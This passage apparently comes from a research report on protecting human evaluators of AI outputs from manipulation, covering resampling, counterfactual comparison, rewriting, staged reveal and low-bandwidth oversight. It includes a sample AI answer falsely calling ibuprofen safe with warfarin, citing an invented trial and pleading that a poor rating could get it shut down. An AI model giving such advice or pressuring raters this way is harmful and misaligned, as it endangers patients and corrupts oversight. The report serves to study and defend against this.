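The parity claim also applies better to the kind of attacker Christiano had in mind, which predicts the effect of each message before sending it, than to a policy trained with RLHF, which can produce misleading answers without any such prediction. If a developer used a copy of that policy as the screener, the two would be equally capable, but the copy might be no better at recognising misleading answers than the policy was at avoiding them.

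Christiano listed several ways his model simplifies reality. Nobody has defined ideal deliberation precisely. An AI system that defers to people does more than treat their judgments as evidence. The attacker may also know things about other people that the defender doesn't. He compared the problem to computer security and thought it might prove too hard for civilisation to cope with, although it didn't seem especially hard in principle.

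### A conversation with nothing visibly wrong

The attack that worried Dai would look like an ordinary conversation about philosophy or about how one should live, with an AI system choosing each remark to lead the listener to one conclusion. The conversation might well depend on a false claim, but a philosophical one that neither the listener nor his AI system could recognise as false. To recognise it, they would need to know which kinds of reasoning lead reliably to true conclusions in philosophy, and nobody does. (Dai was also concerned that filters would end up steering moral progress.)

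Christiano imagined an attacker who thinks of a few things a person might plausibly say and picks the one that moves the listener furthest towards the attacker's chosen conclusion. Any of those remarks would be harmless in a normal conversation, but small errors add up when the attacker picks the most useful remark every time. Christiano expected the defender to notice after a while that the errors kept pointing the same way.

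Suppose that ordinary remarks push the listener towards or away from the conclusion by varying amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of one unit. At each turn, the attacker thinks of four remarks and uses the one with the strongest push towards the conclusion. That remark pushes by about one unit on average. Roughly 15% of ordinary remarks push at least that much, so it doesn't stand out. But after ten turns the total is about ten units, which an ordinary conversation would reach less than once in a thousand times.

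This calculation works only if the defender knows that ordinary remarks average zero. If the conclusion is correct, honest remarks may well favour it by about one unit each, so an honest conversation will also total ten. Christiano conceded this point. The defender can tell which of two remarks pushes harder, but it never sees the other remarks the attacker considered, so it can't tell whether the push is surprisingly strong or simply reflects good reasoning. Christiano thought this problem would arise only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know but the listener and his AI system don't, or when the listener wants to defer to a process that involves other people. Something similar often applies when evaluating a capable AI model, because the model may know things the evaluator doesn't.

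### Drawing more answers from the same policy

A developer who trains its own policy is better placed than Christiano's defender because it can give the policy the same request 20 or 500 times and see what else the policy might have written. The detector in *Alignment Tampering* already used about that many samples, so the number is not a serious obstacle. If an attacker picked the most persuasive of four answers the policy had written, the developer could generate a similar set and see how unusual the chosen answer was.

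In RLHF, however, most of the selection happens during training. In the earlier chicken example, the starting policy gave the confident answer one time in ten, and hard optimisation raised this to 86%. About 17 of 20 new answers from the trained policy would be the confident one, so it would look normal. The developer should also sample from the starting policy, which would give the confident answer about twice in 20. The comparison would show that training had made the confident answer far more common, but not why, because training also makes an answer more common when evaluators approve of it for good reasons.

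The starting policy might also be biased. Christiano assumed that unselected remarks would lead somewhere the listener would endorse, but a language model's first drafts reflect whatever its developers trained it on. If a policy reasons before it answers, considering several arguments and writing out only the most persuasive, every new sample will be the result of the same kind of selection. The developer would need to see the discarded arguments too, but the model's written reasoning might not include them.

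The developer also has to find out what effect each answer has. It could show each of 20 answers to ten different evaluators, but that takes 200 readings for one request and exposes people to the answers the screen is supposed to keep from them. It could instead use a model to predict the effects, but the predictions would have to be good, and the developer would still need some human readings to check them. Resampling gives the developer information that Christiano's defender lacked, but it doesn't answer Dai's question, because a sound argument can also be much more persuasive than the alternatives.

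### Comparing with what else she might have read

The second test does not require anyone to recognise manipulation. It appears in an appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report is mainly about how to get an AI model to reveal facts that it has worked out but that its overseers can't see, such as whether a thief has replaced a diamond with a fake. The researchers doubted that their methods would also get a model to reveal subtle manipulation, so they relied on the fact that this kind of manipulation is rare unless someone is choosing their actions very carefully to bring it about.

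In their example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world picks a ten-second advertisement for you to watch. Five years later, you have decided paperclips are wonderful and spend your time making them. Asking you then whether anything went wrong would be useless, because you would say you were delighted. But before you watched the advertisement, you could have watched many others, and you had no strong preference among them. In almost all the futures where you watched a different one, you think devoting your life to paperclips is a bad idea. That makes the one future where you disagree suspicious, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked.

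Applied to a screen, the test would have three steps.

1. Before the evaluator reads an answer, collect alternatives that she would have been equally happy to read.
2. Predict or measure what she would conclude after reading each one.
3. If few of the alternatives lead to the same conclusion as the original answer, hold that answer back, or use the average conclusion instead.

Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether a mathematical proof is valid, and the policy writes 20 assessments of it that look equally good in advance. Reading any one of 19 of them would leave her 90% confident in the proof. The other describes a flaw in the seventh step and would leave her only 10% confident. Her average confidence across all 20 is 86%. If the screen uses the average, the unusual assessment lowers her confidence by four points instead of 80.

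If the flaw is invented, the test has worked well. But perhaps the seventh step really does divide by a number that could be zero, and the other 19 assessments missed it. The screen would then discard the only correct assessment, because the assessment is equally rare in both cases. To know which case was more likely, the developer would need to check proofs to find out how often this policy invents flaws and how often it finds real ones.

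Twenty samples also give only a rough estimate of how often the unusual conclusion occurs. If one in 20 leads to it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. If the true share is 5%, a developer who draws 20 assessments has a 36% chance of seeing no such assessment. More samples would narrow the range, but they would not show whether the unusual conclusion was correct.

Dai raised this problem with Christiano after the report came out, asking why the method wouldn't also filter out a friend's good arguments for changing your values. Christiano agreed that, if everything worked, it would filter out anything that significantly changed your values unless you specifically wanted it to. You could still eat, because you know that you want food and not some random arrangement of atoms, and you could still choose which arguments to hear. But if you can't define the difference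 between a friend who is helping you and one who is manipulating you, he wrote, "you're on your own". People could reflect separately until they were wise enough to tell whom to trust, talk only to people they already trusted, or agree early on not to use powerful AI advisers. These options are of little use to a developer who has to decide this week which answers to show its evaluators.

The report describes a case where the normal condition is rare. Humans are adapted to a particular atmosphere. If most other mixtures of gases slowly deranged them without anyone noticing, a comparison across many possible atmospheres would make madness look like the correct result of careful thought. Christiano and colleagues propose treating the average as a presumption, which can be overturned by showing that one situation is much closer to the conditions humans are used to. A screen could need the same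 kind of exception. If a policy has learned to flatter people in 19 answers out of 20, the plain answer is the unusual one, and the test would block it.

The comparison can also miss manipulation. Several manipulators might all want the same thing, so when one advertisement fails to convince you, another succeeds, and your conclusion hardly varies. Christiano hoped to deal with this by varying all the manipulators' decisions at once, though he did not know whether that was realistic. For a developer, the equivalent would be a bias present in every answer the policy gives, however many the developer samples.

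Christiano and colleagues assume that the defending AI system is as sophisticated as the attacker, because the defense requires predicting where each alternative would lead. They consider this prediction fairly easy when an AI system is choosing among its own actions, but possibly an open problem when another agent is choosing. A developer screening its own policy is closer to the easy case because the alternatives are texts it can read, but it still has to decide which of them would have looked equally good to the evaluator beforehand. This is probably true of two equally long assessments of the same proof, but probably not of a bare verdict and a ten-page argument.

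In a later discussion, Christiano described his approach as something like a whitelist, in which people decide in advance what they want to be influenced by. For evaluators, the list might include a test case they can run, a quotation they can look up or a line of algebra they can check. The assessment that found the division by zero would then get through even though it was unusual. The invented flaw might get through too, but the evaluator would check the seventh step and find nothing wrong.

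A developer could build the list by having a model argue for claims known to be true and claims known to be false, using one technique at a time. The developer would keep the techniques that work much better for the true claims. Making many factual claims might not qualify, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

This should work best for mathematics, programs and quotations, where people already agree on how to check an answer. Dai's philosophical conversation is much harder, because there is no agreed set of true and false conclusions to test the techniques on. Christiano acknowledged a related difficulty, which he credited to Dai. People's values develop partly through talking and competing with one another, so it may be hard to separate the social influence they want from manipulation by someone with an AI adviser.

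## Blocking, rewriting or summarising an output before it is rated

Many answers mix influence that a screen should allow with influence that it should stop. Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. The policy writes a careful answer, which warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and advises her to ask a doctor or pharmacist first. It also writes this one:

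> Absolutely, ibuprofen is perfectly safe with warfarin. Warfarin acts on clotting factors and ibuprofen acts on platelets, so neither drug interferes with the other. A 2019 trial by Harlow and colleagues found no extra bleeding. I have tried very hard to help you, and a poor rating could get me shut down.

Nobody ran that trial, and the last sentence is an appeal for sympathy. The argument in the middle is harder to fault because both statements about how the drugs work are true. But two drugs that weaken clotting in different ways add to each other's effect, and ibuprofen can also make the stomach bleed.

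A screen could deal with this answer in six ways.

| Form of screening | What the evaluator sees |
|---|---|
| Withholding | Nothing |
| Cutting passages | The first two sentences, without the trial or the appeal |
| Rewriting in a neutral style | "People taking warfarin can take ibuprofen. Warfarin acts on clotting factors and ibuprofen acts on platelets, so they do not interfere. Harlow and colleagues (2019) found no extra bleeding." |
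| Summarising | "Advises that the combination is safe because the drugs work differently. Cites a trial." |
| Answering fixed questions | "Does it advise taking both drugs? Yes. Does it warn of bleeding? No. Does the cited trial exist? No." |
| Revealing it in stages | The advice, then the argument, then the trial, then the full original, with her rating recorded before each new part |

### Withholding the whole answer

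Withholding an answer from the evaluator protects her from every hazard in it, because an appeal she never reads can't sway her. But she also can't judge the answer, so the developer loses her verdict on a clear example of dangerous advice.

In some crime laboratories, a case manager knows the details of an investigation and gives each examiner only what the analysis requires. A fingerprint examiner, for example, receives the prints but doesn't learn whether the suspect has confessed. In an early experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, found evidence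 of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

Critics of this practice argue that context makes decisions more accurate, and they have a point, since most suspects who confess are presumably guilty. In *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, William Thompson replies with a statistical model in which context changes how much similarity an examiner requires before declaring a match. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, the model shows that even a small drop in this threshold can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

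The same arithmetic applies to ratings. Suppose correct answers look better than wrong ones by two standard deviations on average, and an evaluator sets her cut-off halfway between them. She approves 84% of the correct answers and 16% of the wrong ones. If an appeal for sympathy lowers her cut-off by half a standard deviation, she approves 93% of the correct answers but 31% of the wrong ones.

An appeal for sympathy is harder to withhold than a confession, because it is part of the text the evaluator rates. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, describe the same difficulty in handwriting analysis, where an examiner has to study the letters but may be biased by what the words mean.

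### Cutting the harmful passages

If the screen cuts the appeal for a good rating and the invented trial, the evaluator can concentrate on the advice, but the confident tone and the misleading argument remain. Her rating may also be too generous, because she doesn't know that the original answer contained the appeal and the made-up evidence, which were two of its worst faults. The developer would have to penalise those faults separately and use her rating only for the rest of the answer.

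Cuts can also change the meaning of the text. If the answer had called ibuprofen safe "unless your doctor has told you to avoid it", a screen that cut that clause would make the advice worse than what the policy wrote. The appeal might also have helped by putting a wary evaluator on her guard. It would be simpler to show her the whole answer with a note to ignore the appeal and the trial.

### Warning the evaluator instead

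Courts have long relied on such warnings. When jurors hear something they shouldn't have, the judge tells them to disregard it. A judge deciding a case without a jury often has to read evidence to rule it inadmissible, and then disregard it herself.

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested whether judges can ignore information that the law requires them to disregard. They gave short hypothetical cases to 265 American judges at five training conferences. For each case, some judges read a version containing such information and others read a version without it.

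| Information the judges had to ignore | Decision without it | Decision with it |
|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff's private offer to settle for $175,000 | Average award of $1,396,000 | Average award of $612,000 |
| The plaintiff's private demand for $10 million | Average award of $808,000 | Average award of $2,210,000 |
| A plaintiff's damaging admission to his lawyer | 55.6% ruled for him | 29.2% ruled for him |
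| The sexual history of an alleged rape victim | 49.1% convicted | 20% convicted |
| What the police found in a search | 23.9% thought the search justified | 27.7% thought the search justified |

In the cases about the admission and the sexual history, the last column covers only judges who had just ruled the information inadmissible. The judges did better in two other cases. They ignored a confession that the police had obtained improperly, and the result of a search did not significantly affect whether they thought the search was justified. However, the search experiment was small and had only about a 20% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, so it could not rule out a modest effect.

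These cases were hypothetical, and a real trial would give a judge many more details to consider. Even so, the judges had legal training, years of experience and a professional duty to ignore the information, all of which paid evaluators have less of. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies with 8,474 participants, in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts despite instructions to ignore it.

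The comparison with AI evaluators is imperfect because much of what the judges had to ignore was true and relevant. The plaintiff in the admission case was suing over a film credit, and a recording showed that he had never asked for it. A judge has a reason to keep relying on that recording, because ignoring it knowingly makes the decision less accurate, but an evaluator who learns that the warfarin trial doesn't exist has no such reason to keep relying on the trial.

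A warning that corrects a false claim should therefore work better than one that asks the evaluator to ignore something. Research on jurors offers some indirect support. A passage quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* describes the effect of inadmissible evidence as small but robust, and reports that instructions to ignore evidence favouring the prosecution worked less well when they gave no reason. Wistrich and colleagues cite an experiment in which making jurors suspicious of why someone had disclosed information reduced or removed its influence. An evaluator might likewise discount the appeal for sympathy if the note explained that such appeals tend to raise ratings.

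But a note cannot do much about the clotting argument unless the screener already knows that the argument is wrong. Judging by the settlement cases, numbers are also a problem. If an answer claims that doctors rate its advice nine out of ten, the evaluator may give it a higher score even after a warning.

### Rewriting the answer in a neutral style

A neutral rewrite removes "Absolutely", the appeal and any decorative formatting. It leaves in the misleading argument and the invented trial, and both may look more trustworthy in sober prose. It also prevents the evaluator from judging the original tone, even though users would see it and false confidence about a dangerous drug combination is a serious fault.

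How much a rewrite helps depends on how strongly style affects people, and the evidence so far suggests that formatting alone has a fairly small effect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. In a small check on 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. With only 60 choices, that is hard to distinguish from no preference. Four of the five AI models that judged the same pairs chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, so a developer who uses AI models as raters has more reason to remove formatting.

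*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), a much larger study, found a similar pattern in human votes. It analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare two anonymous answers. The analysis controlled for which model wrote each answer and for the answer's length, vocabulary and sentence structure. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into roughly 53 wins in 100. More varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17%.

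In a simpler analysis limited to formatting, the advantage of bold text was about 22% overall and 36% for health questions, although the estimates for individual topics are uncertain. The advantage was much weaker when users had exchanged several messages with the models before voting. Users chose whether to continue, so this doesn't show that longer conversations make people less sensitive to formatting.

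These studies measured the effects of formatting and word choice, and neither tested confidence or appeals for sympathy. Flattery and pressure may have much larger effects. If they do, rewriting would be more valuable than the formatting results suggest.

Rewriting can also damage good answers. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) includes instructions for a model that rewrites sentences from peer reviews so that readers can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote them. The strictest version removes hedges, recommendations and numbered references, and limits each sentence to 12–18 words. These rules make sense for hiding authorship, but they would change the warfarin answer's "may cause serious bleeding" to "causes serious bleeding" and remove its advice to ask a pharmacist. A screen for medical answers would need rules that preserve uncertainty, recommendations and sources.

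Even a faithful rewrite leaves some differences between writers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studied AI judges that favour their own answers. A separate model rewrote both answers in each pair in the same style, either attractive or humorous. This reduced the preference but didn't eliminate it, possibly because the judges also favoured the content of their own answers.

### Correcting for style after the rating

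A developer can also show evaluators the original answers and remove the estimated effect of style from the ratings afterwards. For bold text, this means adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ × (b(A) − b(B))),

where b is the amount of bold text in an answer, measured in standard deviations, and γ is the effect of bold text on evaluators' choices. The developer estimates γ from many comparisons, then ranks the answers by r alone. An 11% increase in the odds corresponds to a γ of about 0.10.

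Suppose the wrong warfarin answer beats the careful one in 60 of 100 comparisons and has one standard deviation more bold text. The correction would lower its predicted wins to about 57. Evaluators would still prefer the wrong answer, because the formula has no term for the appeal or the misleading argument.

The correction can change rankings substantially. When Zilinskas and colleagues corrected for all the features they had measured, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard, a similar correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. It isn't clear that the new rankings are better. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven tests of AI capability, the ranking corrected for formatting agreed slightly less with every test than the uncorrected one did, although all the differences could be due to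 chance. Bold text may sway voters unfairly, but better models may also write more clearly structured answers, in which case the correction removes some of the difference in quality that the ranking is meant to measure.

It is also unclear which features matter most. *WorldPM* (2025) applied a similar correction when testing a model trained on human preferences and found that length had more influence than markdown. In the French votes, however, bold text had a slightly stronger association than length.

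Correcting scores afterwards adjusts only for an average effect, which is its main weakness. If the confident tone stops an evaluator from looking up the trial, the developer can't work out from her score what she would have found. Rewriting the answer before she sees it could prevent this. Correction leaves the original answer intact, and the developer can redo the correction later with different assumptions, but it works only for features that someone thought to measure.

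A developer could also combine the two methods by randomly showing some evaluators the original answer and others a neutral rewrite. The difference between their ratings would measure the effect of style when the content is the same. Zilinskas and colleagues call for this kind of experiment.

### Summaries and fixed questions

A summary goes further than a rewrite because it also leaves out content. This is most useful for long outputs, where a summary can bring forward a damaging fact from the ninth paragraph. It also removes the appeal and the tone of the warfarin answer. But the evaluator has to trust the summariser. If the summary says the answer "cites a trial", the invented trial sounds real, and she doesn't have the name she would need to look it up. If the summariser accepts the clotting argument, it may explain the argument more clearly than the policy did. If it adds that the argument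 is wrong, it largely determines her rating.

A developer could reduce this dependence by requiring summaries to quote the main claims, names and numbers exactly. If evaluators consistently rated summaries of medical answers higher than evaluators with plenty of time rated the full answers, the summariser would probably be leaving out something important.

Fixed questions leave the summariser less freedom. The developer writes one set of questions for all medical answers, and another person or model answers the questions for each one. An evaluator who reads "Does it warn of bleeding? No" and "Does the cited trial exist? No" can tell that the warfarin answer is poor without seeing its appeal, its tone or its clotting argument. Mistakes in these replies still reach the evaluator. Whoever answers the questions might be persuaded by the clotting argument and say yes to "Is the advice correct?"

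The evaluator also can't judge anything the questions leave out. An answer could pass every question and still be incomprehensible, or unkind to a frightened patient. A developer could add a question about kindness, but adding one for every possible fault would be impractical. A much more extreme version of this approach restricts evaluators to a very small set of possible inputs.

Evidence from criminal justice gives some reason to expect fixed questions to help. To predict whether an offender will commit another crime, assessors can use a standard scale with a few fixed items, such as age and past convictions. Oberlader and Verschuere cite research showing that such scales generally predict better than less structured methods and leave less room for bias. They also note that assessors regularly override the results with their own judgment, which makes the final predictions worse. Wistrich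 and colleagues suggest that the judges who ignored the result of the police search may similarly have applied a rule of thumb, for example that an officer's vague claim to have smelled drugs isn't enough, whatever the search had found.

### Revealing the answer in stages

Staging lets the evaluator see everything eventually, but records what she thought before each new part. Forensic scientists call a similar procedure linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner first studies the print from the crime scene and writes down its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. This makes the examiner less likely to find features in a smudged print just because the suspect's print has them. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI moved towards this approach partly because it had misidentified Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, and an official review found circular reasoning in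 that identification.

Dror and colleagues propose that examiners also record their confidence at the first step, and that laboratories limit later changes. An examiner could easily revise a tentative judgment, but changing a confident one might require a second examiner who hasn't seen the suspect's print. A laboratory could also let examiners add to their first analysis without deleting anything. The researchers did not test these proposals.

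*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method that puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. For the warfarin answer, the evaluator would see the bare advice, then the argument in neutral wording, then the trial and the result of a search for it, and finally the original text. If her rating rose only at the last stage, the tone or the appeal would probably be the cause, because that stage adds no medical information.

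These rules would not stop the clotting argument from persuading an evaluator who knows nothing about warfarin. She would begin with low confidence, so the rules would let her change her mind when she read it. The same flexibility allows a good argument to persuade her, as it should. Limits on changing a rating give much less protection to evaluators who have to learn the subject from the answer than to those who already know it.

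The one direct test of sequencing among these studies found no benefit from delaying irrelevant details. Oberlader and Verschuere asked 308 people, most of whom had no experience of assessing criminals, to apply a standard risk scale to a fictional rapist and then decide how far to rely on its result. One group never saw the irrelevant details of the case, another saw them before using the scale, and a third saw them after using it but before making the final decision. Irrelevant details led people to depart further from the scale, and the results were about six times more likely if the delay made no difference than if it reduced this bias.

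This experiment used a single fictional case and did not test limits on changing an earlier judgment. It also measured only the final decision, which the third group made after reading the irrelevant details. The tone and the appeal cannot influence a rating that an evaluator records before seeing them, so a developer who uses stages should train on that rating. The developer can still use the final rating to measure how much they changed her mind.

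## Letting evaluators see only very small, tested inputs

Summaries and fixed questions shorten what the evaluator sees, but someone still has to read the whole answer first, and it can mislead that reader instead. Paul Christiano proposed a stricter arrangement in which nobody reads the whole answer. Many people, or many copies of an AI model, each see a tiny piece of it, and every piece comes from a set small enough for researchers to test beforehand. The screen lets through only inputs in which earlier tests found no hazard, so it doesn't have to recognise hazards as they arrive.

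The idea comes from Christiano's broader plan for training capable AI, iterated distillation and amplification. A person answers hard questions with help from many copies of an AI assistant (amplification). Developers then train a new assistant to reproduce the whole group's answers (distillation), and the person starts again with copies of the new assistant. If some argument can corrupt the person at the start, every later assistant may inherit the weakness.

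### Why more evaluators don't help

Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes someone stop cooperating. He counts being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions as part of cooperating. For example, a clever argument might convince a group member to sabotage the group's work. Most judgment hazards are milder than such attacks.

Christiano contrasts attacks with rare, random lapses. If each of three people goes bad on one day in a million, and their bad days are independent, a majority vote goes wrong on only about three days in a trillion. He calls this reliability amplification. Voting doesn't help against an argument that works on everyone, because ten copies of the same person who hear it will all become saboteurs. Similarly, it helps with random rating errors but not with errors caused by a confident style.

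*Security amplification* is his term for combining many cooperative members into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

### Judging an answer that nobody reads

The group works with short messages in which labels stand in for some of the content. A member can view the content behind a label, send another member a question about it, or pass the label on without viewing the content. Christiano calls this meta-execution.

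Suppose the group has to judge the wrong answer about warfarin. The first member sees only "Is [answer] good advice for [user]?" She asks which drug [answer] recommends and which drug [user] already takes, and other members find the names, each reading a few words. Someone who has seen neither text then gets the question "Can ibuprofen cause bleeding?", and someone else gets the same question about warfarin. Another member learns that [drug 1] and [drug 2] can both cause [harm] and decides whether taking both is a risk. Nobody reads the appeal for a good rating or the whole argument about clotting factors and platelets.

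In Christiano's simplest example of an attack, a model fails whenever its input contains the phrase "not playing solitaire". If each member reads only a single word or a description of the sentence's structure, no member encounters the phrase. An attacker could still try to get one member to write the phrase to another, but this would be difficult if members varied their wording at random.

Misleading arguments are harder because the group eventually has to decide whether the argument is sound. Christiano suggests hiding the content of each step behind labels and asking whether [x] follows from [a] and [b]. The group can then review its record of those steps and ask whether they should have convinced it. This would probably work for the clotting argument, because a member who saw only its false assumption would have little reason to accept it.

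But an attacker might find an argument that stayed convincing no matter how often the group re-examined its reasoning. More rounds of security amplification wouldn't help against it. Christiano found it hard to imagine a plainly wrong argument with this property, and he wasn't sure that being convinced by one would count as a mistake.

### When a piece is simpler than the whole

Splitting a question protects the group only if the pieces are simpler than the original, so Christiano needed a measure of complexity. He imagined picking a question at random by a mixture of harmless methods, such as typing random letters or asking about something in his own life. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, its complexity is

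k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A question that turns up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that turns up once in a million tries has about 20. A long but common question can therefore be less complex than a short string of random letters.

Half the time, the process works in a particular way. It produces a random question, considers the N smaller questions that the group would ask in order to answer it, and picks one of those. Suppose that several questions, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, would all lead the group to ask the same subquestion Q′. "When did the bank fail?" could come up in deciding whether the failure helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Each route contributes half of µ(Qᵢ), divided by N, so

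µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The sign is "greater than" because the process can also reach Q′ by its other methods.

Suppose N is 16 and 100 questions, each with a probability of one in a trillion, lead to the same subquestion. The subquestion then has a probability of at least 100/32, or about 3.1, in a trillion, which makes it at least 1.6 bits simpler than each original question. If only ten questions lead to it, the bound falls to 0.31 in a trillion, and the formula no longer guarantees any simplification. The break-even point is 32, or 2⁵, equally likely questions, so Christiano concludes that each subquestion must throw out about 5 bits of information about the question it came from.

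Someone who sees a piece must therefore be unable to guess the original. The question "Can ibuprofen cause bleeding?" easily meets this requirement, because thousands of questions could lead to it. "Does the difference between clotting factors and platelets make ibuprofen safe with warfarin?" probably doesn't, because it reveals nearly the whole argument.

Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k⁰ the complexity below which the group can't split questions. Christiano hopes that kᴬ is larger than k⁰. Suppose kᴬ is 40 bits and the group can split every question into pieces of at most 27 bits. An attacker who sends the group a 40-bit attack fails, because no member sees it whole. To succeed, he has to find an input that leads the group to assemble a 40-bit attack and show it to a member, and that input should have to be more complex than the original attack. Christiano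 wants to build groups out of groups in this way until the simplest attack is too complex for anyone to find.

But the number of pieces grows very quickly. At 1.6 bits a step, getting from 100 bits to 27 takes about 45 steps. With each question split into 16 subquestions at every step, the last step alone would involve more than 10⁵⁰ questions. The plan therefore depends on distillation, which replaces a whole group with one trained model before the next step. The bound may also be too pessimistic, because simple questions can also arise in other ways. Christiano did not defend the details. He was sure this was not the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one.

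### How few inputs are few enough

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ (100 million) questions would contain no attack. He felt unsafe assuming this for numbers like 10³⁰, and he didn't know where attacks would start to appear between those two numbers. These are guesses about a thoughtful AI researcher who has heard about every known danger, and a freelancer working through a queue of ratings might be easier to attack.

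In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders named two ways of organising the work. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between 15 minutes and a day to look at as much of the input as she can. In low-bandwidth oversight, she sees only inputs from a finite set, and she can pass on other information without looking at it. Saunders also converted Christiano's two figures into more familiar units.

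| Unit | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | about 27 | about 100 |
| Pixels, each in one of 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Words in any order, from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |

The word counts in the last row look too high, because they imply only 2.6 bits per word. Even allowing for how predictable English is, a word usually carries around five bits, which would reduce the counts to about 5 and 20 words. By either estimate, the 52-word warfarin answer is too long for both sets.

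Testing even the smaller set is a large job. Christiano estimated that one person thinking of a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year. Ten people would produce 2 million a year and need 50 years to reach 10⁸. But a person can write a pattern that generates many questions at once. If every 30 seconds of work yielded 50 questions, the same ten people would finish in a year, and they would only have to try out the questions that looked like possible attacks. Christiano also suspected that people looking for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so 2 million deliberate attempts might be worth between 20 million and 2 billion random ones. None of this makes it practical to test 10³⁰ inputs, which would take a computer checking a billion inputs a second about 30 trillion years.

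Finding no attacks in a random sample also doesn't show that every question is safe. If researchers draw 10⁸ random questions and find no attack, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 3 in 10⁸ of what the process produces. But if there are 10⁸ equally likely questions, 10⁸ random draws would miss about 37% of them, and an attacker could choose one of those. Listing the inputs and testing each one would be safer.

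Another difficulty is that human evaluators remember what they have read. Christiano's design avoids this for its AI members by keeping a copy of each one as it was before it read anything, so the next question can go to a copy with no memory of the last. After two inputs from a set of 10⁸, a human evaluator has seen one of 10¹⁶ possible sequences, and after four she has seen one of 10³², more than the number that worried Christiano. Testing each input alone wouldn't reveal a series of individually harmless remarks that together do harm, which is the kind of conversation Wei Dai was worried about. A developer could mix pieces of many unrelated answers so that no single answer controlled the sequence an evaluator saw, but a policy that produced all of those answers could still influence the mixture.

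### Replacing the evaluator with a table

Saunders pointed out that if a set of inputs is small enough to test, developers could record a person's response to every possible input and use that record, a lookup table, in place of the person. Anyone who doubts that a huge number of such tables working together could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could do it.

Drug interactions are a good case for a table. Two thousand medicines form about 2 million pairs, so ten people working at Christiano's rate could consider every pair in a year. Evaluators would then not have to judge whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and no appeal for sympathy could change the entry. But if the table must also cover five age groups, 50 existing illnesses and three doses of each drug, it needs 4.5 billion entries, 45 times as many as Christiano's smaller set.

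Saunders thought the comparison with a table removed one of the main attractions of Christiano's plan, the hope that AI systems would pick up common sense by learning from human reasoning. With low-bandwidth oversight, people first have to work out how to reason in explicit steps, which the AI system then learns. This might include steps for philosophy, which has no agreed method. When a table would be too large to write down, people could follow a detailed manual instead. They would notice a spelling mistake that a table couldn't handle, but little else, because the inputs would be only a few words long.

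In the discussion under Saunders's essay, one commenter suggested having a high-bandwidth system design the low-bandwidth one, since unaided people might not be clever enough to do it. Another objected that if an attack had corrupted the first system, it might put the same attack into its design, corrupting whoever checked it. A reply suggested that a smaller high-bandwidth system might finish the design before anything went wrong. If each member has a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of becoming corrupted, a system of 10²⁰ members would contain about 100 corrupted ones, while a system of 10¹⁵ would have only a 0.1% chance of containing any. This assumes that members become corrupted independently, but attacks are dangerous because they may corrupt many members together.

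### What people lose when they see only fragments

Some skills are lost when a task is split into small pieces. Dai's example was translation. A good translator reads the whole sentence and draws on knowledge of French that she couldn't write down as rules. If each member of the group sees only a word or two, the translation gets worse. Christiano accepted this, and wrote that after enough splitting the group might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. He thought this might be tolerable if the group could still learn to make safe use of outside experts, including human translators. But then the group has to decide how far to trust an expert whose work it can't check, which is much the same problem that evaluators face with a capable AI model.

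In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai extended the example to cooperation. Christiano's plan depends on people having a sense of what it means to help a user while leaving her in control. If that sense is like a translator's feel for French, the group may lose it too. In Christiano's example of how this could happen, one member is asked "What does the user want?" and answers sensibly. Another is asked which action is best according to those values, and also answers sensibly. Every input and every member is harmless, but together the members produce a system that pursues its own estimate of the user's values, which may be wrong, without checking with her.

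Evaluators use the same kind of unspoken knowledge. They can usually tell whether a reply would comfort a frightened patient, but not from just two words of it.

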